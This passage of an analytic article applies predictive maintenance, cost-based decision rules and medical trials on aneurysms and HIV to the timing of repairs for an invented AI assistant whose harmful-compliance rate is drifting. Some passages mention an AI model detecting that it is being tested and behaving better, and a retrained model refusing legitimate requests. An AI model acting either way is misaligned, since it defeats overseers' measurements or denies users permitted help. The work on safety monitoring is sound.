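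*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a predictor can look wrong because its warnings worked. For example, a warning of dangerously low blood pressure prompts doctors to give fluids, and the blood pressure never falls. A prediction can also make itself look accurate, as when doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts that the patient will die, and the patient then dies. Similarly, a company that stopped maintaining a version because of an unfavorable forecast might confirm the forecast.

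Acting on an alarm can make it seem much less accurate than it is. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a medical alarm whose real accuracy never changed. When it led doctors to treat an additional 16% of patients, the share of alarms that seemed correct fell to about 65% below its true value. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* likewise finds that an apparent loss of accuracy after deployment may mean the predictor is helping.

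Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by adding back the events that treatment prevented. The company would add the eight crossings its repairs prevented to the two on record. To do so, it would have to know how often its repairs work, and the method handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient. Another option is to ignore the alarm in a random share of cases and see what happens, which gives a clean measurement but leaves some people at risk.

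Researchers can include the intervention in a joint model. In *Individualized dynamic prediction of survival with the presence of intermediate events*, Papageorgiou, Mokhles and colleagues (2019) let a second operation change both the trend in a patient's measurements and the hazard. In one of the prostate cancer studies, researchers predicted each patient's risk under four plans: further hormone therapy now, in one year, in two years, or not at all. A company would similarly want to compare the risk if it repairs its AI model now with the risk if it waits.

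Unlike a doctor, a software company can repair the assistant that people use and keep an unrepaired copy for testing. If weekly retraining caused the drift, the company would have to keep retraining the copy on the same data, since a frozen copy would stop drifting. The copy's test results would then show whether the metric would have crossed the threshold, without exposing users to the copy. The copy can't reproduce drift that comes from changes in how people use the assistant unless the company also keeps testing it on fresh samples of their requests.

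## What does predictive maintenance teach about acting on forecasts?

Engineers have long had to decide whether to service a machine that still runs. Servicing it too early wastes the life left in its parts, and waiting too long lets it break down. Predictive maintenance uses measurements to time the work. Nearly all the evidence on it comes from engines, ships and pumps rather than AI.

### Three policies

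The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which sets safety standards for ships, describes the main options in its *Guidance Notes on Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2004). The right-hand column gives an equivalent of each option for the invented assistant.

| Policy | When the work happens | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Run to failure | After the part fails | Repair when the rate reaches 3.0% |
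| Age replacement | At a fixed age, whatever the part's condition | Replace every version after six months |
| Condition-based maintenance | When a measurement shows that failure is coming | Repair at a lower rate, such as 2.0% |

ABS accepts running equipment to failure only where the failure is an acceptable risk, as with a pressure gauge that has a second gauge beside it. Otherwise, it recommends considering condition-based maintenance first if the failure gives detectable warning.

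### When early replacement pays

Nakagawa and Zhao (2013), in *Comparisons of Replacement Policies with Constant and Random Times*, give the standard formula for the long-run cost of age replacement. If engineers replace a part at age $a$, or earlier if it fails, the cost per unit of time is

$$C(a) = \frac{c_p + (c_f - c_p)\,F(a)}{\int_0^a S(t)\,dt}$$

Here $c_p$ is the cost of a planned replacement, $c_f$ the cost of a failure, $S(t)$ the chance that the part survives past age $t$, and $F(a)$ the chance that it fails by age $a$. The numerator is the average cost of one replacement, and the denominator is the average time a part stays in service.

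Suppose a planned replacement costs $1,000, a failure costs $10,000, and parts last two years on average. In one of Nakagawa and Zhao's examples, the hazard starts at zero and rises with age. A part scheduled for replacement at eight months has a 14.4% chance of failing first and stays in service for 0.631 years on average. The average cost is $(1{,}000 + 0.144 \times 9{,}000)/0.631$, or about $3,600 a year. The last column gives the cost for parts with the same average life but a constant hazard.

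| Replacement age | Yearly cost, rising hazard | Yearly cost, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $5,000 | $8,800 |
| 8 months | $3,600 | $6,300 |
| 1 year | $3,800 | $5,800 |
| 2 years | $4,400 | $5,300 |
| Only at failure | $5,000 | $5,000 |

When the hazard rises with age, replacing the part at eight months is close to the best choice and saves 27% compared with waiting for failure. Replacing it every three months saves nothing. With a constant hazard, early replacement loses money at any age, because a part that has survived a year is as good as a new one. Even for the part with the rising hazard, early replacement saves nothing at any age once planned work costs half as much as a failure.

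The calculation requires knowing how the hazard changes with age. *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy* (Fox, 1965) considers what to do without that knowledge. If engineers know only the average life, the policy with the best worst-case cost is to replace parts only when they fail. Failures also provide more information, since a planned replacement shows only that the part would have lasted longer. Fox therefore suggests making no planned replacements at first.

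For dangerous failures, ABS instead advises starting with short intervals and lengthening them as experience accumulates. Fox was minimizing average cost, which makes little sense when a single failure could do serious harm. A developer whose model might help someone build a weapon should follow ABS, even with no failure records.

### Age is often a poor guide

NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) describes why airlines came to doubt fixed overhaul schedules. Their records showed that many items did not become more likely to fail with age, so an age limit had little or no effect on the failure rate. In a laboratory test of 30 identical bearings, lifetimes varied so widely that NASA concludes no time-based schedule would be effective for them. Fixed intervals still suit parts that corrode, wear away or weaken with use.

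A US Navy analysis of submarine maintenance, published on the trade site Reliabilityweb, also found that problems with the hydraulic cylinders that move certain valves were unrelated to age. It found no evidence to support replacing the valves at 160 months, and regular pressure and timing tests could already detect deterioration.

Overhauls can cause failures, through mistakes in the work or defects in new parts. ABS calls the second kind "infant mortality" and gives electronic components as an example. AI models seem closer to this pattern than to wear, since the GPT-4o and Claude Code problems each began with a change. A company that replaced a sound version every six months as a precaution would risk a bad update each time.

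Testing more often just after an update would work better. These extra tests can be small if they only have to catch large jumps. If compliance jumped from 1% to 5%, a daily test of 300 requests would show about 15 compliances instead of 3.

### How much warning there is

Condition-based maintenance depends on the P-F interval, the time from the point where engineers can first detect a coming failure (P) to the failure (F). In ABS's example, the interval is six months and inspections are monthly. A fault that becomes detectable just after an inspection goes unnoticed for a month, leaving five months for the repair.

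ABS recommends inspecting at least twice per P-F interval, and more often if that would leave too little time for a repair. Frequent checks also help when a single check can miss the fault. If each check has a 60% chance of catching it, two independent checks will both miss it 16% of the time, and four will all miss it less than 3%.

Engineers often have to guess the P-F interval. ABS describes pumps on which weekly vibration tests had found early signs of failure. Repairs were delayed for six to eight weeks and the pumps kept running, so the interval was probably at least six weeks, and testing every three weeks would be enough. If the interval varies much from pump to pump, this is weak evidence, and ABS advises inspecting at intervals well below the shortest likely P-F interval.

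For the invented assistant, P can be the week when the CUSUM alarm described earlier goes off, and F can be the week when the true rate reaches 3.0%. The table ignores random variation in the weekly counts.

| Drift per week | Alarm | Crossing | P-F interval | Time to spare after a four-week repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Week 6 | Week 20 | 14 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 0.2 points | Week 4 | Week 10 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
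| 0.3 points | Week 3 | Week 6.7 | 3.7 weeks | None |

If the drift is three times as fast, the alarm comes only three weeks earlier, but the crossing comes more than 13 weeks earlier. At 0.3 points a week, the company could not finish a repair before the crossing even if it started on the day of the alarm. It would need a faster repair or a larger test, which could detect the drift sooner.

A step change from 1.0% to 4.0% has no P-F interval at all, so only a test before release can catch it in time.

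### Choosing the level at which to act

Under a control-limit policy, work begins when a measurement reaches a set level short of failure. The level has to leave room for further deterioration while the repair is under way. With the Wiener model from earlier, a simple control limit for the assistant is

$$c = D_0 - \mu(L+\tau) - z\sqrt{\sigma^2(L+\tau) + SE^2}$$

where $D_0$ is the action threshold, $\mu$ the average weekly drift, $L$ the lead time and $\tau$ the review interval. The last term is a safety margin for random movement, with volatility $\sigma$, and for test error, $SE$. Setting $z$ to 1.28 allows about a one-in-ten chance that the true rate will be above the threshold when the repair arrives.

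The assistant's average drift over five weeks is 0.5 points, and the safety margin is about 0.6, so the control limit is about 1.9%. The week-10 result of 2.0% already exceeds it. If tests ran every four weeks instead of every week, the limit would have to be lower.

A low limit leads to unnecessary repairs. If the true rate settled at 1.5% and stayed there, about one weekly test in eleven would still be 1.9% or higher. Waiting for two such results in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in 125 pairs of weeks, but it would take another week. ABS suggests cheaper first responses to a high reading, such as repeating the test or testing more often.

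Engineers can also choose the limit to fit a budget. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) does this for simulated aircraft engines. It looks for the level of wear at which to overhaul an engine so that the engine gets through a set period without an unplanned failure and maintenance takes no more than a fixed number of crew-hours. The engine records contain no maintenance, so the researchers had to assume what an overhaul achieves. An AI developer that has never repaired this kind of drift would likewise have to assume what a repair achieves.

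### Scoring forecasts of remaining life

Those engine records come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation that researchers have used for years to compare forecasting methods. They train a method on engines with complete histories, then give it other engines' records, cut off before failure, and ask how many cycles each engine has left. The usual score for one engine is

$$s = \begin{cases} e^{-d/13} - 1 & d < 0 \\ e^{d/10} - 1 & d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

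where $d$ is the predicted remaining life minus the actual one. Lower scores are better. If $d$ is positive, the engine fails sooner than predicted, so maintenance based on the forecast could come too late. An error of 20 cycles in that direction scores 6.4, but the same error in the safe direction scores only 3.7.

The penalty grows so fast that a few engines can determine which method scores best. A single forecast that is 50 cycles too long scores 147, as much as 23 forecasts that are each 20 cycles too long combined. The score also rates one number per engine rather than a probability distribution, so it rewards a forecaster for shifting the estimate toward an earlier failure. That may be good for safety, but it makes it harder to weigh the cost of a repair.

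### From benchmark to practice

A method that does well on C-MAPSS may do much worse on a real fleet. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues imposed an exponential rate of damage on the simulated engines, so every engine deteriorates in broadly the same way and eventually fails. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a method would raise an alarm for a machine that was never going to fail. This matters for a compliance rate, which may well drift without ever crossing its action threshold.

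The test rules also vary. According to *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life* (2025), many studies cap remaining life at 125 cycles because engines with 150 and 200 cycles left show too little wear to tell apart. *CruiseBench* (2026), which uses a newer and more realistic version of the data, finds that results change with the cap, the stage of flight and how researchers thin out the sensor readings. Error rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

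There is less evidence from working factories. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (Coulibaly and Hamlich, 2026) compares 13 systems that use software agents and virtual copies of machines, along with two reviews. Ten of the 13 were supported only by an experiment, a prototype or a simulation. The results listed are mostly accuracy, speed and uptime. The paper lists no false-alarm rates or maintenance costs, the two figures a company would most want before acting on an alarm, though it covers only a narrow part of the field. The airline and submarine records are stronger evidence, and they support dropping some scheduled maintenance rather than trusting long-range forecasts.

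### Noticing a crossing late

An inspection can also miss a crossing because the test has become too easy. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulates this for AI capabilities, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete:

1. Extend METR's trend, in which the length of task that a model can complete half the time doubles about every seven months, to 2030.
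2. Assume that a test task costs about twice as much to run when it would take a person twice as long.
3. Every three months, design a full test with tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time.
4. Cut the budget, dropping the hardest and most expensive tasks first.
5. Simulate the results many times, and record when the test shows that the model has passed a threshold of about two weeks of human work.

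Bova compares two ways of reading the results. One fits a curve of success against task length and estimates where it crosses 50%. This method detected the crossing on time even with large budget cuts. The other adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, and compares the total with a fixed number. It worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late or, in a growing share of runs, not at all, because the required total is hard to reach without the hardest tasks, even for a very capable model.

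The comparison favors the first method because the simulated results followed the kind of curve it fits. Bova also measures the delay only in runs where detection eventually happened, so the figure leaves out the worst cases.

The estimated delays don't carry over to harmful behavior, because it doesn't follow METR's trend and harmful requests have no natural scale like task length. But cutting the expensive part of a test is still dangerous. Suppose 400 of the invented company's 2,000 requests come at the end of long conversations, which cost the most to run. In week 10 the assistant complies with 6% of those and 1% of the rest, or 2.0% overall. If the company drops the long conversations to save money, the measured rate falls to 1.0%. If they were also the source of the drift, the measured rate will stay flat while the true rate keeps rising.

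### Maintaining an agent's skills

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, apply condition-based maintenance to the "skills" that AI agents increasingly rely on, which are written procedures for jobs such as deploying a website. A skill can go out of date without anyone editing it, because the software and web services it refers to change. They built a monitor called SkillGuard to find such skills before they fail.

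SkillGuard first identifies which details a skill depends on, then checks only those. For example, it would check a version number in an installation command but not one in a comment. A simpler monitor that checked every web address and version number raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing important had changed. SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases, and it caught 24% to 76% of known problems, depending on which of five language models it used.

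The results were less impressive on live services. Of 49 real skills, 22 had gone out of date, and SkillGuard flagged 12 of them (55%). It also raised false alarms on 2 of the 27 sound skills, although reviewers later decided that those two had real problems too.

The alarms also helped with repairs. A language model fixed an out-of-date skill 10% of the time when told only that it was out of date, and 78% of the time when given the exact detail that had failed. With a plain description of the change, it succeeded 60% of the time, and the difference between 60% and 78% could be chance. Most repairs counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which doesn't prove that the skill works.

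SkillGuard detects existing problems rather than forecasting new ones. But it monitors the cause of a failure instead of waiting for the agent's success rate to fall. A company could do the same for compliance by logging changes to prompts, filters and training data. When the compliance rate rose, staff would have a short list of changes that might have caused it, and they could quickly undo some of them.

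### Where the analogy breaks down

Uckun, Goebel and Lucas (2008) list the assumptions behind forecasting for machines, including that all such systems age and that damage only accumulates. Neither assumption holds for a model, whose compliance rate can fall by itself when a routing fault clears or users move on. Unlike a high reading from a worn bearing, one from a model may go away, so it is worth repeating the test before starting an expensive repair.

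Predictive maintenance can also draw on records from fleets of similar machines. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction from complete degradation trajectories* (Le and Nguyen, 2026) describes the C-MAPSS datasets as small, with 100 to 249 engine histories each. By the paper's calculations, knowing the physics of the wear can reduce the number of histories a neural network needs by up to a factor of 100, while assuming the wrong physics can make forecasts worse. An AI developer usually has only a few earlier model versions to learn from and no known physics of drift.

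Engineers run accelerated life tests, which cost millions of dollars for aircraft engines. The invented company could run a similar test because it can copy its model exactly. It could retrain ten copies of its assistant on different samples of its usual data, at many times the normal pace, until each copy's rate reached 3.0%. This would show how much crossing times vary when retraining causes the drift, but not when users cause it.

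Unlike a bearing, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better. If the company retrains the assistant on the same 2,000 requests it is tested on, the measured rate will also probably fall further than the rate among real users. Keeping some requests out of every repair would reveal the difference. Once a filter blocks one phrasing of a harmful request, some users will look for another, so a repaired assistant may drift back sooner than its first ten weeks would suggest.

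The biggest practical difference is that developers can often undo a change. OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. If the invented company could restore a good version in a day instead of spending four weeks on a repair, its control limit would rise from 1.9% to about 2.4%, and it would make fewer unnecessary repairs. But a rollback works best against a bad update, which past readings can't predict. It doesn't address a shift in what users ask, and undoing ten weeks of retraining would remove whatever the company had gained from it. Forecasts and control limits are therefore most useful for slow drift, when there is time to act but no quick fix.

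## When does acting early beat waiting for the trigger?

In week 10, the invented company has a rising metric, a forecast and a repair that takes four weeks. It can start the repair now or look again next week. Waiting can save money if the repair would be cheaper later or might prove unnecessary, but it does harm if the metric crosses the threshold before the delayed repair is ready.

### The rule

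Putting off the decision by one review moves the earliest date for a finished repair from week 14 to week 15. Let $p$ be the chance that the true rate reaches the threshold before week 15, $H$ the harm that the week's delay does if that happens, and $K$ the cost that waiting saves. Waiting then does harm of $pH$ on average and saves $K$, so acting now is better when

$$p > \frac{K}{H}$$

Suppose that starting the repair this week would take engineers off a product launch and cost $50,000 more than starting next week, and that being a week late with the repair would do $250,000 of harm. The ratio is 0.2, so the company should act if the chance of a crossing is above 20%. The company only has to judge how many times worse it is to be a week late than to start a week too soon (five times, in this example), so it can avoid putting a price on harm to users, which would be hard to defend.

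The rule looks one week ahead, and the company applies it again at every review. Liang (2026), in *Parity-Skeleton First-Passage Dynamics and Optimal Intervention in Two-Sided Discrete Monitoring Systems*, derives a version for a process that starts afresh after each intervention. The operator should intervene as soon as

$$h > \frac{J}{C_F - C_P}$$

where $h$ is the chance of a crossing in the next period, $C_F$ the cost of a crossing, $C_P$ the cost of a planned intervention and $J$ the average cost per period of intervening now. $J$ plays the part of $K$, because waiting another period spreads the cost of the intervention over a longer time.

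Liang calculated the best policy for several artificial processes. For a process with no drift, waiting for the crossing was best when a crossing cost three or five times as much as a planned intervention, but not when it cost ten times as much. For one with moderate drift, planned intervention cut costs by 1%, 22% and 52% at the same three ratios. The benefit of acting early therefore depends heavily on the cost ratio, and a rough estimate of that ratio may be more useful than a slightly more precise forecast.

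### The assistant in week 10

With straight-line drift, the first-passage formula gives a 10% chance that the assistant's rate will reach 3.0% within five weeks. That is below 20%, so the company should wait.

If the rate grows by a constant percentage instead, the same formula applies to the logarithm of the rate. The distance to the threshold is $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.405, and the average weekly rise is $\ln(2)/10$, or 0.069. With a volatility of 0.075 on this scale, which matches 0.15 percentage points at a rate of 2%, the chance of a crossing is 44%, so the company should act.

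The table applies the rule at each review, assuming that the rate has followed its expected path up to then.

| Week | Chance of a crossing within five weeks, straight line | Chance of a crossing within five weeks, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3% | 16% |
| 9 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 44% |
| 11 | 16% | 62% |
| 12 | 25% | 77% |

If the rate rises in a straight line, the chance first exceeds 20% in week 12. That is four weeks before the latest date the company could start a repair and have it ready by the expected crossing. The extra time allows for the rate rising faster than expected. If growth is exponential, the repair should have begun in week 9.

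The company needs only a rough estimate of the ratio. If the ratio is below 0.1, acting in week 10 is better under both models, and if it is above 0.44, waiting is better under both. The shape of the drift matters only between those two values.

### When both models fit

As an earlier section showed, eleven weekly results aren't enough to distinguish the two shapes. The company can still decide whether to act early or wait by averaging the costs of each option over both shapes.

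| Choice in week 10 | If the line is right | If the exponential is right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Wait a week | $24,000 | $111,000 | $67,000 |

If the company considers the straight line and the exponential equally likely, the chance of a crossing is 27% and it should act. Acting when the line is right wastes $26,000, while waiting when the exponential is right loses $61,000. The company should therefore act even if it thinks the line is somewhat more likely, and wait only if it is at least 70% confident in the line.

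The break-even current rate is about 2.15% if the company trusts the linear forecast, 1.8% if it trusts the exponential, and 1.9% if it considers them equally likely. The company should act when the current rate is above break-even. These rates are control limits like the one in the previous section, but they come from the costs instead of a chosen error rate.

Even with a straight-line forecast, the 10% rises to about 16% after allowing for error in the slope, and to roughly 20% after also allowing for error in the current rate. So a company that uses only its best estimates will tend to wait too long.

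Using the wrong model can raise costs in other ways. In Liang's simulations, a schedule designed for independent movements cost 37% more than the best schedule when each movement strongly tended to continue the last. The best time to intervene in that case was after 19 periods instead of 70. When the persistence was weaker, the extra cost was under 5%.

### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule counts every crossing before week 15, but acting now can't prevent all of them. Under exponential growth, the rate has a 25% chance of crossing the threshold before week 14, too soon for even a repair that starts today to prevent it. If harm builds up while the rate is above the threshold, the company should still act now, because the repair will end the harm a week sooner.

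If the harm comes all at once, as it might from a public announcement that the assistant had failed its safety standard, only crossings between weeks 14 and 15 should count. The chance of a crossing in that week is 19% under exponential growth, just below the 20% line. The company would then narrowly prefer to delay the repair, but only because the repair is too slow to prevent most of the danger, so it should look for something faster.

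Another assumption, that no harm occurs below the threshold, is false for a compliance rate, since a harmful answer does the same damage whether the overall rate is 2% or 3%. Suppose that users send 100,000 harmful requests a week and that the test requests are representative of them. By week 14 the rate on the straight line is 2.4%. A repair that returned it to 1.0% would prevent about 1,400 harmful answers a week, even if the rate were never going to reach 3.0%.

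If the company values each of those at $20, starting a week sooner is worth another $28,000. Adding the $24,000 from the table gives $52,000, slightly more than waiting saves, so acting early now comes out ahead under the straight-line forecast too. When most of the harm comes from individual answers, as it does here, the forecast crossing hardly matters, and the company should compare the harm it can prevent each week with the cost of the repair.

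The risk of side effects is a reason to wait only if waiting might avoid the repair altogether, because the company faces that risk whenever it does the repair. Retraining might make the assistant refuse legitimate requests or introduce a new fault. Say the repair costs $200,000, its side effects cost another $20,000 on average, and there is a one-in-ten chance that engineers will trace the rise this week to a prompt change they can undo. Waiting then saves a further $22,000 on average. This raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.29, just above the 27% chance of a crossing at even odds, so the company should give its engineers the week.

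In general, acting now is better when

$$pH + B > K + S$$

where $B$ is the harm below the threshold that an earlier repair prevents, and $S$ is the expected cost and side effects of repairs that waiting would make unnecessary.

The company can often avoid the choice by starting with work it can abandon. It might collect training examples and reserve computing time this week, which would keep the week-14 date possible, and decide next week whether to go on. If that costs $15,000, the ratio falls to 0.06, and a 10% chance of a crossing justifies it. The engineers can look for a faulty prompt in the same week.

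### What another week or a larger test is worth

Waiting also brings one more test result, which may help the company tell whether the line is right. If the company knew it was, it would wait and save $26,000 compared with acting. At even odds, knowing the shape would therefore be worth $13,000 on average.

Waiting one more week would not show which prediction is right, even with a perfect measurement. The two predictions for week 11 differ by about 0.04 percentage points, while the true rate moves at random by about 0.15 points a week.

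A larger test could measure the current rate more precisely, and the forecast is sensitive to that rate. Under the straight-line trend, the chance of a crossing within five weeks is 1% if the current rate is 1.7%, 10% if it is 2.0%, and 36% if it is 2.3%. A result of 2.0% from 2,000 requests is consistent with all three rates. A test of 20,000 requests would cut the standard error from 0.31 percentage points to 0.10.

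That precision is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. At even odds between the shapes, the company plans to act. Suppose there is a one-in-six chance that the larger test will show a rate near 1.7%, where the averaged chance of a crossing is only 7%. With that result, the company would wait, which would lower its expected cost from $50,000 to about $17,000. One-sixth of that $33,000 saving is $5,500, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that and takes days instead of weeks.

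The company should run the larger test now, before it moves the engineers, rather than wait a week for the next ordinary result. At even odds, the delay causes $17,000 more in harm than it saves, and a test of 2,000 requests provides only a small part of the information needed to justify that.

### Small aneurysms, where waiting did as well

All these figures for the assistant are invented, and no trial has compared early and late repairs of AI models in this way. Doctors have run such trials for patients whose measurements are drifting toward the level at which they would treat, where they must also decide whether to treat now or keep watching.

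An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a swelling in the body's main artery. It usually causes no symptoms until it ruptures, and only about 20% of patients survive a rupture. Surgeons can repair it beforehand, but the operation kills some patients. Doctors usually measure the swelling by ultrasound and consider surgery when it reaches 5.5 cm.

The UK Small Aneurysm Trial enrolled 1,090 patients between 1991 and 1995 and compared early surgery with surveillance. According to *Final 12 year follow up of surgery versus surveillance in the UK*, 63.9% of the early-surgery group and 67.3% of the surveillance group had died after 12 years, a difference that could easily be chance. Three-quarters of the surveillance group eventually had the operation. An earlier follow-up had shown a modest survival benefit from early surgery. Zepf reports in *Tips from Other Journals* that the trial's researchers suggested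 early-surgery patients might have been more successful at giving up smoking. If so, the benefit had little to do with the timing of the operation.

*Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports the American trial, ADAM, which randomly assigned 569 patients with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.4 cm to immediate surgery and 567 to checks every six months. After an average of 4.9 years, the risk of death was 21% higher with immediate surgery, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% lower to 54% higher. Early surgery had no clear benefit even though the operative death rate was only 2.7%.

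This happened because the risks of operating and of waiting nearly canceled out. By the end of the trial, 92.6% of the immediate group and 61.6% of the surveillance group had had the operation, so waiting spared about 31 patients in every 100 from surgery. At an operative death rate of 2.7%, that avoided roughly 0.8 deaths per 100 patients. Eleven patients under surveillance had a rupture and seven of them died, or about 1.2 deaths per 100 patients in that group.

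Surgeons can now repair many aneurysms through a blood vessel, without opening the abdomen, but this safer operation did not clearly change the answer. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial that compared early repair by this method with surveillance in 728 patients with aneurysms of 4 to 5 cm. Over an average of 20 months, only two patients in each group had a rupture or died of their aneurysm. Four events are too few to show which policy is better, but they show that there was little harm to prevent. Doctors also used a second trigger in the surveillance group, offering repair if an aneurysm grew by more than 0.5 cm in six months, even if it had not reached 5.5 cm.

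### How long until 5.5 cm?

Surveillance works only if doctors measure often enough to detect the crossing. The RESCAN project gathered records of 15,475 patients from 18 studies to estimate how often they need to measure. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the growth and rupture rates*, Thompson, Brown and colleagues (2013) fitted a growth curve to each patient's measurements and calculated when the risk of passing 5.5 cm would reach 10%.

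| Current size, men | Average growth per year | 10% risk of exceeding 5.5 cm | 1% risk of rupture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm | 1.3 mm | 7 years | 9 years |
| 5.0 cm | 3.6 mm | 8 months | 17 months |

At the average growth rate, a 5.0 cm aneurysm would take about 17 months to reach 5.5 cm, but one man in ten reaches that size in less than half the time. A clinic that scheduled the next scan by the average would often scan too late, just as the company would often act too late if it planned its repair around week 20.

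The table also shows that passing 5.5 cm is much more common than rupture, so being somewhat late is usually survivable. Thompson and colleagues found that lengthening the scanning interval from three months to six for aneurysms of 4.5 to 5.4 cm made almost no difference to cost-effectiveness. For the smallest aneurysms, scanning every two years instead of every year saved money and was slightly better value overall.

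However, one threshold may not suit everyone. Women's aneurysms ruptured almost four times as often as men's, and the RESCAN analysis suggests that a lower threshold for women may be justified. Sweeting (2017), in *Using predictions from a joint model for longitudinal and survival data*, proposes choosing the time of surgery for each patient individually. The method forecasts each aneurysm's growth and rupture risk, then picks the operation date that gives the longest expected life.

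The company's rule can be applied to that model's inputs. A planned operation kills 1.9% of patients. Only about 45% of patients with a rupture reach surgery, and 37% of those die, so a rupture kills about 72%. The ratio of the two death rates is 2.7%. RESCAN puts the yearly risk of rupture at 0.64% for a 5.0 cm aneurysm. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* puts it at 3.5% for aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm, based on patients who were unfit for surgery. The usual threshold is therefore about where the yearly risk of rupture passes 2.7%.

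This is only a rough check, because waiting a year usually postpones the operation instead of avoiding it. Sweeting considers the evidence for operating at 5.5 cm rather than later fairly weak. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death* also notes that aneurysms just above 5.5 cm seem to have a low risk of rupture. Clinics learn little about larger aneurysms because they operate on most of them, so Sweeting had to extrapolate the risk beyond the threshold. An AI developer that repairs every model at 3.0% will also learn little about what happens at 4%.

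The speed of growth matters as well as size. In Sweeting's model, each extra millimeter of growth per year multiplied the risk of rupture by 1.78, and each extra millimeter of size by 1.09. The growth estimate is uncertain (range 1.22 to 2.61) because the data included only 33 ruptures.

### HIV, where waiting did worse

Doctors used to delay drug treatment for HIV until the patient's count of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys, fell to a set level. Trials had shown that treatment should begin before the count fell to 250 cells per cubic millimeter, but the evidence on starting above 350 came mainly from observational studies that disagreed with one another.

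Some doctors argued that another trial was unnecessary because the data already supported treating nearly everyone, according to *When to start antiretroviral treatment*, a history of the controversy. The trial's community advisory board wanted the decision about when to start treatment to be based on trial evidence instead of expert opinion.

The resulting trial, START, enrolled 4,685 people with counts above 500 at 215 sites in 35 countries. Half were to start treatment at once and half were to wait until their count fell to 350 or they became ill. The main outcome combined serious AIDS-related illness, other serious illness and death. *Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy in Early Asymptomatic HIV Infection* (INSIGHT START Study Group, 2015) reports 42 such events with immediate treatment and 96 with deferred treatment, a 57% lower hazard (95% confidence interval 38% to 70%). After about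 60% of the planned events had occurred, an independent board found the result so clear that it recommended offering treatment to everyone.

In the deferred group, 57 of the 96 events happened while the patient's CD4 count was still above 500, well before the trigger of 350. Missed triggers can explain few of the events, since only 5 happened below 350. Patients spent only 4% of their follow-up time below that count, and those who started treatment typically did so at 408. The CD4 count was a poor guide to the harm the virus was already doing, so even perfect monitoring of it would not have helped much.

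Immediate treatment had little measurable downside. Life-threatening events other than AIDS occurred in 73 patients in each group, and unplanned hospital stays were about equally common. But patients take these drugs for life, and an average follow-up of three years is too short to rule out later side effects.

The benefit was large in relative terms, but immediate treatment prevented only about 0.8 serious events per 100 people per year, so roughly 130 people had to start early to prevent one event in a year. *Prioritization of antiretroviral therapy in patients with high CD4 counts* (Schechter, 2018) reports that people under 30, or with low levels of virus in the blood, had virtually the same risk in the first 18 months whether or not they started at once.

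### Why the trials came out differently

| Part of the decision | Small aneurysms | HIV with a CD4 count above 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of acting | 2.7% to 5% of patients died after surgery | No increase in life-threatening events |
| Harm before the trigger | Rupture in about 0.6% of patients a year | Most of the deferred group's serious events |
| Time to the trigger | From 5.0 cm, 10% of men pass 5.5 cm in 8 months | Half the deferred group had started treatment after 3 years |
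| Effect of acting early | No clear gain in survival | 57% fewer serious events |

Both conditions usually progress slowly compared with the time it takes to arrange treatment, so doctors could nearly always respond soon after the trigger. The speed of progression therefore doesn't explain the difference. Waiting was workable for both conditions, but it is only worthwhile if it also saves something, which it didn't for HIV.

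For aneurysms, $K$ and $S$ were large because some patients died of an operation they might never have needed. Harm below the threshold was rare. For HIV, early treatment did patients little harm, and $B$, the harm it prevented before the trigger, was most of the total. If HIV treatment had killed one patient in 30, waiting would have been clearly better.

Both trials compared treating everyone now with treating each patient once they reach a fixed level. Neither tested using forecasts to treat early only those patients who seem about to reach it. The trials are good evidence about which costs and harms matter, but they don't show whether acting on individual forecasts would beat both policies. Sweeting's method offers a way to act on such forecasts, but it rests on a model instead of a trial.

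### Which responses are worth starting early?

A compliance rate resembles the HIV case in that each harmful answer counts whether the rate is above or below 3.0%, so much of the harm can occur before the formal trigger. Whether the company's response is more like a drug or an operation depends on what the response involves.

The table gives plausible times for the assistant. The last two columns show the chance that the metric crosses its threshold before the response takes effect if the company delays the decision by a week.

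| Response | Time to take effect | Main side effect | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger test | Days | None for users | Prevents no crossing itself | Prevents no crossing itself |
| Tighter filter | 1 week | Blocks some legitimate requests | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| Rollback | 1 day | Loses recent improvements | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Retraining | 4 weeks | May introduce new faults | 10% | 44% |
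| Withdrawal | 1 day | Users lose the assistant | Almost zero | Almost zero |

More testing is the easiest response to justify early, since it doesn't affect users and the company can stop at any time. It makes sense to test more often as the metric nears the threshold, just as clinics scan aneurysms more often as they grow. But the RESCAN results suggest that extra measurements soon stop being worth the effort when the response is quick and a small overshoot does little harm.

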